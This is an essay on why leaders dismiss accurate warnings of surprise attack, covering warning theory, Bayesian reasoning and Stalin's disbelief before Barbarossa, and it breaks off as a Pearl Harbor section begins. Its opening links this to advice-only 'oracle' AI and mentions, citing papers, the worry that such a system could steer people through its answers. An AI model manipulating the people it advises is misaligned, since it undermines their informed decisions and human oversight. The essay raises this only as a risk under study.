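# Why leaders dismiss accurate warnings of surprise attack, and what this predicts for superhuman advice

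## What counts as a dismissed warning

A surprise attack is one that its victim does not expect, or expects at another time or place. Before several of the best-known surprise attacks, leaders received accurate warnings and did not act on them. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes an example from early 2022. The United States kept telling its allies that Russia would invade Ukraine, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to get home overland.

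Any artificial intelligence that only gives advice faces the same difficulty. One long-standing proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe is to let it only answer questions, a design known in the AI safety literature as an oracle. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) starts from the fact that such a system changes the world only when a person acts on its words, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces an oracle's influence to its users' decisions. Both papers treat this as a danger, because a system could steer people through its answers. But it also means that a correct answer prevents nothing if nobody believes it. Superhuman advice is advice from an AI more accurate than the best human experts, on grounds the recipient cannot fully check. Leaders who received it would face an alarming claim and see only part of the reasoning behind it, as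 they often have with intelligence warnings.

### Five places where a warning can fail

A warning is a message telling someone able to act that an attack is likely or coming. It rests on an assessment, which is analysts' judgment of what the raw reports (intercepts, photographs, agents' accounts) mean. Beyond this, usage is inconsistent. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that American writers on warning often contradict one another about its basic terms. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recalls a group of US military planners who argued for more than ninety minutes about what an unambiguous warning of war would look like without getting any closer to agreement.

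Several people handle a warning between the enemy's first preparations and a leader's order, and any of them can lose it. Copple sets out a four-part chain from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken: an intelligence service observes the enemy's action or misses it, analysts read it rightly or wrongly, decision-makers act or do not, and what they do helps or does harm. Ikani divides the ground differently, into analysis, delivery and the leader's receptivity, which is how ready a decision-maker is to believe a warning and act on it. Combining the two schemes, and keeping belief apart from action, gives five points of failure:

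1. Nobody collects the evidence.
2. Analysts have the evidence and misinterpret it.
3. Analysts get it right, but their assessment does not reach the leader, or reaches the leader too late to be of use.
4. The leader receives the assessment and does not believe it.
5. The leader believes it and does not act.

A leader dismisses a warning only by disbelieving it or failing to act on it. The Korean War shows why cases need to be classified carefully. According to Grabo's *Strategic Warning* (1972), for at least a year before North Korea attacked in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month naming a date for the attack. The sources were doubtful, little intelligence was collected on North Korea, and analysts thought the final preparations were exercises. American intelligence never said in its official publications that an attack was coming, so no leader had such an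 assessment to reject. Someone who later found the monthly reports could still truthfully write that Washington had been told of an attack.

Popular accounts routinely group the five failures under some phrase like "they ignored the warnings". They rarely lack examples because, as Wirtz observes in *Theory of Surprise*, after a surprise attack someone can generally find accurate evidence, or even an analysis that predicted it, somewhere in the intelligence pipeline. Ikani points out that if collection and delivery both worked and the leader disregarded the result, calling the whole process a failure invites governments to reform the parts that worked.

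In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an influential paper on intelligence failure, Betts (1978) argued that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that decision-makers make the crucial mistakes most often, professional analysts occasionally, and collectors of raw information seldom. This is one scholar's judgment about well-known failures, and real cases are harder to sort than the ranking suggests, because a leader's disbelief can affect intelligence work before anyone writes a warning. Before the Iranian revolution, Kitchens writes, American policymakers were so confident in the Shah that they did not ask whether his rule would survive, and analysts had no incentive to raise the matter. That would be classified as a failure of collection and interpretation, even though the policymakers' confidence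 contributed to it. A definition of dismissal that counts only assessments that reached the leader will therefore miss some failures for which the leader is partly to blame.

The line between disbelief and inaction is also blurry. Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, interpreted the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as showing that officials received and believed a general warning from intelligence, but that commensurate protective measures did not follow. He adds that some observers think the officials believed the warning only up to a point, and did not commit to the judgment as they might have if they had reached it themselves. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," which describes the same gap between receiving a warning and being fully convinced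 by it.

According to Proctor, most writers on warning agree with Kissinger that a warning succeeds only if it persuades. A Pentagon handbook that Proctor cites says instead that a good warning enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing. Ikani similarly allows that leaders may take a warning seriously and still reject it on its substance. The handbook's standard seems better, because if persuasion were the test, a frightening but mistaken warning that sent an army to the border would count as a success. It also allows that a leader who dismissed an accurate warning may have had good reasons at the time.

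### Strategic warning, tactical warning and false alarms

Strategic warning is warning that an enemy intends or is preparing to attack, without the exact time or place. Tactical warning is warning of a particular attack, including when and where it will happen. In 1945 Japan had strategic but not tactical warning of the Soviet attack on its army in Manchuria. According to Grabo, the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East from December 1944, and by July they had correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack the army and would be ready to do so at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the army had no immediate warning of it.

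In Davis's account, strategic warning helps officials choose which of many plausible dangers to prepare for, while tactical warning lets them block a specific attack. An article in Small Wars Journal concludes from this distinction that Pearl Harbor and 11 September were tactical surprises, though people commonly call them strategic because they were so large. Analysts disagree about which kind of warning a government should rely on. Davis wanted more effort on strategic warning because no intelligence service can uncover every plot. The political scientist Erik Dahl compared failures with successes and concluded, according to a summary of his book by the terrorism research consortium START, that attacks are stopped by precise tactical intelligence in the hands of leaders willing to listen.

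Grabo argued that the evidence often does not become clearer as an attack gets closer, so a leader who is unsure cannot count on waiting for better evidence. The big movements of troops and supplies, which outsiders can see best, may finish weeks before the attack. The remaining preparations are staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final orders, which are hard to see from outside. There may even be an apparent lull.

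Timing also produces false alarms. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by an attack, either because the warning was mistaken or because the enemy postponed. A study that Grabo cites found that attackers delayed about 44 per cent of 162 planned attack dates, kept to about 51 per cent and moved the rest forward. Before the German offensive in the west in May 1940, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, passed the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster reported the plans accurately, but the postponements made his warnings look wrong, and the Dutch ignored the last one along with the others. This loss of sensitivity after repeated alarms is usually called the cry-wolf syndrome.

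A warning can even prevent the attack it predicts. If the defender mobilises in response, and the attacker calls off the attack because surprise is lost, the warning will look like a false alarm. Betts noted this paradox, which he took from the historian Avi Shlaim. The number of false alarms a source has raised is therefore a poor guide to how often it was mistaken.

### How far a warning should move a leader

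Probability theory gives an exact answer to how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, provided they can put numbers on a few things. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds, that is, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

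$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose a house catches fire on one night in 10,000. Its smoke detector sounds on 98 per cent of nights with a fire and, because of steam or burnt toast, on 1 per cent of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.01, or 98, so the alarm is very good evidence of fire. But the prior odds of fire were 1 to 9,999, so the alarm raises them only to 98 to 9,999, or about 1 to 102. The chance that the house is on fire is still just under 1 per cent. The household should get up and look anyway, since looking takes only a minute, but mobilising an army takes far more time and money. A second detector whose faults were independent of the first's would multiply the odds by 98 again and bring them close to even. If the same burnt toast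 set off both detectors, the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

Wars, like fires, are rare. Betts repeats a story about a retired researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was about to break out, and was "only wrong twice". He was nearly always right, but his advice was worthless on the two occasions when it mattered. Two world wars in some 2,400 weeks make the odds of one starting in any given week about 1 to 1,200, and evidence as strong as the smoke alarm would shorten them only to about 1 to 12. This estimate is crude. A leader in the middle of a crisis should start from much shorter odds, and the leader and the analysts often disagree about how much shorter.

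The likelihood ratio is also open to dispute, mostly because of rival explanations, which are accounts other than a coming attack that fit the same evidence, such as a bluff or an exercise. If someone is frying bacon under the detector, and frying alone sets it off half the time, the ratio falls from 98 to about 2. Zlotnick, then a CIA analyst, gave a military example in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972). A large country moves troops towards the border of a small one. An analyst might at first judge this twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. But if the movements follow weeks of threats and military alerts, the only believable alternative to invasion is that the large country is applying extreme pressure, and it would move troops for that too. The ratio drops to about 1, and the analyst's odds barely change. Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognise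 this as typical of the climax of a crisis, when evidence that looks damning in hindsight is almost no help in judging whether an attack is coming.

A rival explanation, such as a bluff, weakens evidence of a planned attack only if it also predicts that evidence. A bluff requires tanks that the other side can see, but it has less need for field hospitals. Copple counts the appearance of field hospitals near the Ukrainian border on 19 February 2022 as tactical warning.

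People also depart from the rule, and in experiments they revised their odds too little. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes work at the University of Michigan in which subjects read about an invented crisis event by event and judged how strongly each event pointed to war rather than peace. When their own judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically estimated 2 to 1. When the scenario pointed just as strongly to peace, they estimated about 6 to 1 for peace. So a person can accept every piece of evidence for war and still underestimate how strongly the evidence as a whole points to it.

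An analyst can also count a low prior twice. One who finds it absurd that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba will, for that reason, doubt the refugees who claim to have seen some, so the same scepticism lowers both the starting odds and the weight given to their reports. There were decent grounds for doubting the refugees, since by 1962 aerial photography had confirmed none of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba from agents and refugees.

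In 1967 the CIA reanalyzed that case with Bayes' rule, using the evidence available in 1962. The analysts set the odds that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba at 1 to 10 in January 1962. By mid-September the odds had risen only to 1 to 3, which supported the official estimate that no such missiles were coming. By the end of the first week of October they were even. Zlotnick acknowledged that the starting figure was partly intuitive, and it strongly affected the result because there were so few separate pieces of evidence. An analyst who had started at 1 to 100 and read every later item in the same way would still have put the odds at only 1 to 10 in October.

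## Stalin and the German build-up, 1940 to June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union before dawn on 22 June 1941, in an operation code-named Barbarossa. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and Joseph Stalin kept to it strictly while Germany conquered most of Europe. After France fell in the summer of 1940, Germany began moving its army east. By June 1941 Germany and its allies had around 200 divisions on the Soviet border, about three and a half million men. Stalin did not let his troops take up firing positions until a few hours before the attack.

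Historians have tried to count the warnings Stalin received. Steury (2006), in a review of *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, mentions a count of 87 credible ones. Burden, in *An Analysis of why Stalin is to Blame for the German Invasion*, cites an estimate of at least 84. These totals make Stalin look foolish, but they leave out the reports that turned out to be wrong. The Russian historian Meltyukhov, in *Upushchennyi shans Stalina* (Stalin's Missed Chance), complains that editors of Soviet intelligence documents have mostly published reports that later events confirmed, originally to show Stalin's guilt. Meltyukhov has his own case to argue, that Stalin was planning to attack Germany, but he is right that this selection hides how much bad information arrived with the good. Steury largely agrees with Murphy but thinks he is too ready to treat every report as a warning.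 Some German troop movements in July 1940, for instance, may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

### The warnings in order

On 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March. Moscow asked for details. The attaché replied on 4 January that the information came from a secret order, which his source had not seen, and that Germany expected to defeat Britain in the spring and then turn east. Meltyukhov compared these messages with the directive, which set 15 May as the approximate date for finishing preparations and called for the defeat of the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over. The best early report was therefore right that Hitler had ordered preparations for war, but wrong about the date and about Britain,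 and the mistake about Britain agreed with what Stalin already believed.

General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent a long report on 20 March 1941. According to Burden, it described a German attack by three groups of forces between 15 May and 15 June. But Golikov concluded that Germany would open hostilities only after defeating Britain, and that reports of inevitable war that spring should be treated as disinformation. Stalin received fairly accurate evidence, but his intelligence chief had already mistakenly dismissed it, so it is hard to say that Stalin himself dismissed a warning here.

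On 3 April 1941, Winston Churchill sent a telegram to Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, to deliver personally to Stalin (Churchill Archives Centre, 1941). Churchill wrote that Germany had been moving tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland but had stopped because of a revolt in Serbia. In a second telegram to Cripps, on 5 April, he explained that this meant Germany had postponed its plans to attack, and that Stalin should use the time to prepare his defences and look for allies. British codebreakers had learned of the tank movements by reading messages enciphered on the German Enigma machine. Churchill could not reveal this source, so Stalin had to take his word for it.

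Delivery was also slow. Cripps did not want to pass the warnings on, according to HistClo's *Allied Ultra and Magic Warnings to Stalin on Barbarossa*. Burden dates the message to 17 April, and *Churchill's Warning to Stalin* (Gorodetsky, 1986) cites telegrams between Cripps and London that continue until 22 April.

In May 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Britain on his own initiative to negotiate peace. The British kept him in isolation and spread rumours that he wanted an Anglo-German alliance against the Soviet Union. *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts, 2018) attributes Stalin's disbelief of later British warnings of a German attack to these rumours. The rumours may also have influenced Soviet assessments. On 2 June Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, gave Stalin a very detailed description of German deployments and concluded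 that a German war on the Soviet Union would probably come after Germany reached an agreement with Britain (quoted in Truman Anderson's 2000 review of Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*).

Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with excellent contacts in the German embassy in Tokyo, had been reporting German war preparations since November 1940. According to Burden, his cable of 5 May predicted an attack in mid-June, and his cable of 15 May predicted one between 20 and 22 June. Global Village Space also cites a cable of 19 May that reported 150 German divisions against the Soviet Union. Sorge's record was mixed, though he is famous as the spy whom Stalin ignored. Meltyukhov finds many inaccurate and contradictory statements in his published cables, and argues that because Sorge got his information from German diplomats, he unwittingly passed on German disinformation too. His cable of 20 June reported the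 ambassador's opinion that war was inevitable but gave no date.

In mid-June TASS, the Soviet state news agency, published a statement saying that Germany had made no demands on the Soviet Union and that rumours of a coming war were baseless. The German government could have used the statement as an opportunity to deny the rumours or name its demands, but it did neither.

A few days later the state security service sent Stalin a report from its sources in Berlin, one of whom, code-named Starshina, worked inside the German air force. Burden dates the report to 17 June and says it warned that an attack could come at any time. In recollections published by the Espionage History Archive as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), a Soviet intelligence chief, apparently Pavel Fitin, the service's head of foreign intelligence, describes an emergency message of 16 June that gave 22 June as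 the date of the attack, and a summons to see Stalin the next day. People who know how events turned out tend to remember their warnings as more specific than they were, so Burden's vaguer version is probably safer. Nobody disputes that Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene language, that the air force source was a disinformer. The historian Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, recalls that the note called for the source's execution, but in Roberts's account it was only an insult.

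On 21 June several sources indicated that Germany was about to attack. In *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (2017), the historian Stephen Kotkin describes German embassy staff leaving Moscow with their paintings, rugs and silver. A Soviet agent in Bulgaria reported that a German emissary expected a clash that day or the next. At seven in the evening Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the German embassy, slipped out to tell his handler that everyone inside expected war that night. Then a German soldier deserted across the border and said that the attack was hours away. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, answered that he and General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, believed the deserter.

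The two soldiers had brought a draft order, and at 10.20 p.m. they left with Stalin's consent to send it. The order, Directive Number 1, warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June. Troops were to occupy their firing positions secretly and disperse their aircraft before dawn, but also to avoid any provocative action and take no further measures without instructions. Kotkin calls this an order for full-scale mobilisation, which seems too strong given these restrictions. Most frontline units never received it, because German advance parties had already sabotaged their communications.

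Khristoforov writes in *Pervye dni voiny* (The First Days of the War), a study based on the Russian security service's archive, that the Baltic military district's air force received an order at about three in the morning to take off at once. Half an hour later the district commander cancelled it because he thought the Germans might be staging a provocation, although reports had already arrived that German aircraft had crossed the border. The district lost 133 aircraft that day.

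### Why Stalin expected no attack that summer

Stalin thought war with Germany would come sooner or later. What he doubted was that it would come in 1941.

One reason was that Germany was still fighting Britain. Germany had lost the First World War on two fronts, and Stalin assumed that Hitler would not repeat the mistake. Germany was also short of raw materials and was importing Soviet grain and oil, which an invasion would put at risk. These premises were all true. But, as Kotkin points out, the British had no army on the continent and could not land one, so attacking the Soviet Union in 1941 would not recreate the two-front war of 1914. Soviet intelligence made this harder to see by undercounting the German divisions in the east. Golikov estimated that 120 to 122 divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain. The actual number in the east was 154, according to a longer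 version of Kotkin's account on the website Weapons and Warfare. Golikov's figures showed the German army divided about evenly between two enemies, as it might be if Hitler had not yet chosen between them.

Stalin also believed, again correctly, that Britain was trying to drag him into the war. A German attack in the east would relieve the pressure on Britain, and Churchill had a long record of hostility to the Soviet state. Because the British had a motive to warn Stalin of an attack whether or not one was coming, their warning was weak evidence. But Stalin treated their motive as a reason to think the warning false, when it was only a reason to give the warning little weight. He applied the same reasoning to newspapers, dismissing their headlines about the coming war as planted provocations because he planted stories himself.

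Stalin's fear that mobilising would bring on the attack explains many decisions that look bizarre in hindsight. He thought that some German generals wanted war more than Hitler did and would use any Soviet move to push him into it. In *Hitler's ideal war weapon* (2000), a review of *Grand Delusion* for Times Higher Education, Roberts explains that the idea of a split in Berlin was plausible because Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, sincerely wanted peace, though his statements bore no relation to Hitler's intentions. Stalin let troops move west in secret but kept them out of combat positions, and he forbade Soviet aircraft to fly within six miles of the border. On 20 June all 25 German ships in the port of Riga prepared to leave, some without finishing loading or unloading. Stalin ordered the port to let them go because detaining them might give Hitler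 a pretext.

Stalin was just as lenient about German flights. Khristoforov reports that 185 German aircraft violated the Soviet border between October 1940 and 10 June 1941, 91 of them after the start of May. On 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one of them to land near Rovno. Its crew blew up the plane, but investigators recovered film showing the railway station at Shepetovka and the surrounding country. According to Steury, Stalin tolerated the flights partly because they would show the Germans that he was strong and was not about to attack. Stalin guessed correctly what pretext Hitler would use, but his care to avoid supplying it did not stop Hitler from justifying the invasion by claiming that a Soviet build-up threatened Germany.

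### The expected ultimatum

Stalin explained the millions of German troops on the Soviet border as an attempt to frighten him before Hitler issued an ultimatum. According to Kotkin, he probably expected Hitler to demand Ukraine, the oil fields of the Caucasus and passage for German troops through Soviet territory to attack the British in the Near East and India. Stalin planned to negotiate, and perhaps to concede something, until it was too late in the year for Germany to invade. By the next summer the Red Army would have finished re-equipping.

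This was a reasonable guess about Hitler, who often used threats to gain territory. Stalin had done the same in 1939, when he presented demands to Finland and tried to negotiate before he attacked.

German deception targeted this belief. The Germans could not hide an army of that size, so they gave false reasons for its presence. One was that the troops were preparing to invade Britain. Hitler had postponed that invasion indefinitely in September 1940, but German military reports kept calling it imminent, and most of the bombers and fighters meant for Barbarossa stayed in the west until the last days before the attack. Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for the landing, and gave his word of honour that he would not attack. Steury notes that some people may doubt the letters are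 authentic, but thinks they cannot be dismissed out of hand.

The other explanation was that Hitler was preparing an ultimatum, which could get him what he wanted without a war. Joseph Goebbels's propaganda officials spread a rumour that Hitler would soon demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up the list of demands himself. Soviet agents reported these stories to Moscow. As a result, Kotkin writes, even Stalin's best intelligence contained predictions of both war and blackmail.

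In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), a study of the warnings, the political scientist Barton Whaley argued that Hitler achieved surprise because a deliberate deception campaign hid his intentions. Earlier explanations had blamed either incompetent Soviet intelligence or, as Nikita Khrushchev did after Stalin's death, Stalin's refusal to listen. The campaign certainly fooled people besides Stalin. British officials at first dismissed talk of a German-Soviet war as wishful thinking, then assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Many still believed this after Enigma decrypts revealed German orders for war. They had better evidence than Stalin and, unlike Soviet officials, did not risk execution for disagreeing with their leader.

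### Three explanations for one build-up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a good rival explanation can protect a mistaken belief. Nobody knows what probabilities Stalin would have given. Suppose that early in 1941 a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Germany will attack that summer, a 40 per cent chance that it will threaten and then present an ultimatum, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do neither. Reports of a huge build-up on the border then arrive. The probability of such reports is 0.9 if an attack or an ultimatum is coming and 0.05 otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the reports under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 1.

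| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the reports | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 19% |
| Ultimatum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 76% |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 5% |

The reports all but rule out peace, but they only about double the leader's belief in an attack, because most of the probability shifts from peace to an ultimatum. The evidence fits an attack and an ultimatum equally well, so an ultimatum always remains four times as likely as an attack, and the probability of an attack can never rise above 20 per cent. Eighty-four accurate reports of tanks and troop trains would therefore leave the leader's belief in an attack roughly the same as it was after the first few.

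Evidence that fits an attack better than an ultimatum would help. A report three times as likely under an attack as under either alternative would raise the probability of attack from 19 to about 41 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 68 per cent.

Planted rumours could lower the leader's estimate of the probability of attack. If he considers a rumour about a lease on Ukraine three times as likely under an ultimatum as under the other two explanations, hearing it after the build-up reports would cut that probability from 19 to between 7 and 8 per cent, lower than before the build-up began. But Germany would also have a good reason to spread such a rumour if it was planning a surprise attack, and a leader who took that into account would give the rumour little or no weight. Stalin was right that his intelligence contained disinformation, but he seems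 to have looked for it mainly in the reports that warned of war.

Reports that named an invasion date should have helped Stalin distinguish an attack from an ultimatum, since a bluff does not need a date, but the dates kept passing. Kotkin counts at least fourteen specific predictions that had expired by 21 June, the first for March 1941 and later ones for dates including 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June. Some informants had been wrong from the start, and others may have been right about a plan that the Germans then delayed, as Colonel Oster was when he gave the Dutch dates in 1940. Stalin could not tell these cases apart. General Tupikov, the Soviet attaché in Berlin, did not name a day. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, he wrote in late April that Germany counted the Soviet Union as its next enemy and that the clash would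 certainly come within the year.

By the evening of 21 June, all but two of the predicted dates for the attack had passed. The remaining predictions were 21 or 22 June and 22 to 25 June. The season for starting a campaign before winter was also running out, so each quiet week made it look more likely that Stalin had gained another year. His confidence therefore rested partly on evidence, though of a limited kind.

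### What fear did to the assessments

Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of the people whose job was to tell him bad news. Burden puts the number of officers purged between 1937 and 1941 at 54,714. Golikov's predecessor in military intelligence, Ivan Proskurov, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and he was shot in October 1941. Golikov had no intelligence experience when he took over. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Golikov did whatever he could to reinforce Stalin's views, and wrote off warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation. Steury adds that he suppressed or altered reports that did not fit those views, and prospered under Stalin.

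People at every level were afraid. Zhukov later recalled that saying plainly that Stalin was wrong could have meant being taken away "to have coffee with Beria". Soviet commanders also risked execution if their troops returned German fire. Zhukov and Timoshenko also held back because they assumed Stalin knew things they did not. General Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the district in the path of the main German attack, spent the evening before the invasion at an operetta in Minsk. When officers telephoned him about German activity at the border, he said that those at the top knew better. But Stalin was relying on assessments written by people trying to guess what he thought.

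Roberts objects that this picture can be exaggerated. Stalin received plenty of intelligence that contradicted him, and although he sometimes reacted furiously, he did not stop the flow or insist that reports agree with his opinions. The surviving documents mostly support Roberts on the facts, since German divisions, airfields and troop trains kept appearing in the reports. Fear seems to have distorted the assessments more, where officials had to say what the facts meant. Golikov's March report and Beria's June report both gave alarming details and then a soothing conclusion. Meltyukhov would blame weak analysis in Moscow more than cowardice, but the two are difficult to separate in Golikov's case because he may well have believed what he wrote.

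A leader who punishes officials for raising alarms also makes their reassurances useless as evidence. If they are frightened enough to say there is no danger whether or not there is any, their reassurances have a likelihood ratio near 1. A warning from one of them should count for more than usual, because he takes a risk in giving it. Vladimir Dekanozov, the Soviet ambassador in Berlin, knew what Stalin thought and what happened to people who contradicted him. After months of equivocation, he reported in June that German actions pointed to an imminent invasion. Stalin decided that British agents had fed Dekanozov disinformation and remarked that he was "not such a smart fellow". Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, had received British intelligence on the German concentrations and still told Cripps that an attack was unlikely. Maisky's opinion should have carried much less weight than Dekanozov's.

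### Irrational, or wrong from a defensible start?

The political scientists Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott give a psychological explanation in their book *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017). In Roberts's summary, Stalin was extremely paranoid, identified with Hitler and trusted him, and had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that he could not bear uncertainty and clung to an answer once he had one. Murphy's evidence can be read similarly. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy argues that Stalin knew virtually everything for months beforehand, and Steury calls it a bewildering paradox that a man who trusted no one trusted Hitler.

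Roberts rejects nearly all of this. He quotes Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, who scoffed that Stalin did not trust even his own people. Stalin would hardly have moved so many divisions west if he had trusted Hitler. Roberts argues that Stalin made a catastrophic but rational miscalculation by assuming that Hitler would calculate as he did. In *Grand Delusion*, Gorodetsky similarly argues that the intelligence was ambiguous and tended to reinforce quite sensible assumptions. Both accept that Stalin deserves blame. Roberts also accepts much of what Bar-Joseph and McDermott say about Stalin's better use of intelligence that autumn.

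Roberts has since come to put more weight on military complacency. He thinks Stalin did not so much disbelieve the reports as consider them unimportant, because he believed he could afford to get the date wrong. This can be put in terms of costs. Let $p$ be the probability of attack, $C$ the cost of mobilising when no attack is coming, and $L$ the loss that mobilising would prevent if one is. Mobilising is worthwhile when

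$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{L}$$

$L$ has to be more than about four times $C$ at a probability of 19 per cent, but only about one and a half times $C$ at 41 per cent. Stalin thought $C$ was enormous, since mobilising might start the war he wanted to put off. He thought $L$ was modest, because Soviet planners assumed that the army would hold the Germans at the frontier and then counter-attack, and he believed that Germany would need another two weeks after the first shots to bring up its main force. Someone with those beliefs could consider an attack more likely than not and still wait. His worst mistake may therefore have been to misjudge what a German attack would be like. German forces struck with full strength on the first day and went on to encircle hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops.

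The theory that Stalin was about to attack Germany himself does little to explain why he disbelieved the warnings. Some writers hold it because Soviet forces stood so far forward, and the former Soviet intelligence officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov made it famous. If it were true, Stalin might have ignored the warnings because he expected to strike before Hitler did. But according to Murphy, Stalin rejected a pre-emptive strike when Timoshenko and Zhukov raised the idea in May. Myakota and Kudryashov (2025), in *Sovetskie plany otveta na voennye prigotovleniya Germanii* (Soviet Plans for Responding to Germany's Military Preparations), find that the General Staff's plans of that spring were working drafts that never became government directives.

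The view that Stalin began from a defensible position is convincing for the spring of 1941, when the ultimatum theory fitted the evidence and the British government also held it. But a prior of 10 per cent might already have been too low. Truman Anderson thinks Gorodetsky pays too little attention to Hitler's ideology, and Roberts remarks that Stalin should have taken Hitler's hatred of Bolshevism more seriously.

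The theory that Hitler wanted concessions is much less convincing for June. By then Stalin had ways to test it, and the evidence was going against it. If Hitler wanted concessions, he should have been glad to hear that Stalin was ready to talk, but Berlin did not answer the TASS statement. Goebbels noted in his diary on 18 June that Molotov had asked to visit Berlin and been fobbed off. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the German foreign ministry, wrote that his main worry was that some generous gesture by Stalin would upset German plans at the last minute. When Dekanozov called on him the same day, Weizsäcker had a map of the Near East laid out to suggest that Germany was thinking about the British. On 21 June the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, left the capital so that Dekanozov could not deliver a protest. Stalin could not read the diaries, but he knew that nobody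 in Berlin would say what concessions Germany wanted. Germany was also taking steps that would be of little use in extracting concessions. Its troops were removing the barbed wire along their side of the border, and Soviet security had learned that saboteurs crossing the border had orders to report to German units on Soviet soil.

Stalin did not count any of this against his theory. Steury describes how, once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy to deceive him, he took the slightest ambiguity as confirmation of how far it extended. By then he had stopped weighing the evidence. His fear of provocation fit his other beliefs, but it too had become a reason to reject almost any precaution.

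Gorodetsky suggests that even in hindsight it is hard to find a safe alternative for Stalin. That may be true of general mobilisation or a first strike, but Truman Anderson doubts that Stalin's choices were so narrow, and some precautions carried little risk. Dispersing and camouflaging aircraft on Soviet airfields would have threatened nobody. Stalin had recently agreed to start on the camouflage, but the order to disperse the planes before dawn went out only on the last night before the invasion. According to Khristoforov, the Soviet air force lost 1,200 aircraft on the first day of the war, 900 of them on the ground.

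## Pearl Harbor, 1941: war was expected, but elsewhere

Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on the morning of 7 December 1941, killing more than 2,400 Americans and sinking or damaging 18 ships. Unlike Stalin that summer, American leaders expected war. According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), they had concluded by late November that conflict with Japan was imminent, and were unsure only when and where it would start. They expected it in Southeast Asia or the Philippines. Fighting did start there too, but no assessment in the last days before the attack named Hawaii as a target.

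Japan had been at war in China for four years and had moved troops into French Indochina. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands responded by imposing embargoes and freezing Japanese assets. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, and the obvious alternative source was the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt kept the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii to discourage Japan from advancing south, which also put the fleet within reach of Japanese carriers. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target" in a foreword excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

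Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, whose main job was to protect the fleet in harbour. Their superiors in Washington were Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff.

### Which codes the Americans could read

Japan used many codes, though people often say that the United States had broken "the Japanese code". In an article on HistoryNet, the historian David Kahn explains how far American codebreakers had got with each by December 1941.

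| Code | Used for | What the Americans could read |
|---|---|---|
| PURPLE | Most secret messages to and from embassies | Nearly everything, usually within hours |
| J series | Embassies and consulates | All but 10 to 15 per cent, after a week on average |
| JN25b | Naval operations | 10 to 15 per cent of each message |
| Flag officers' code | Senior naval commanders | Almost nothing |

American officials could follow Japan's diplomacy closely but could learn very little about its naval planning. The Japanese government never told its ambassadors or consuls about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so no diplomatic message could have revealed it.

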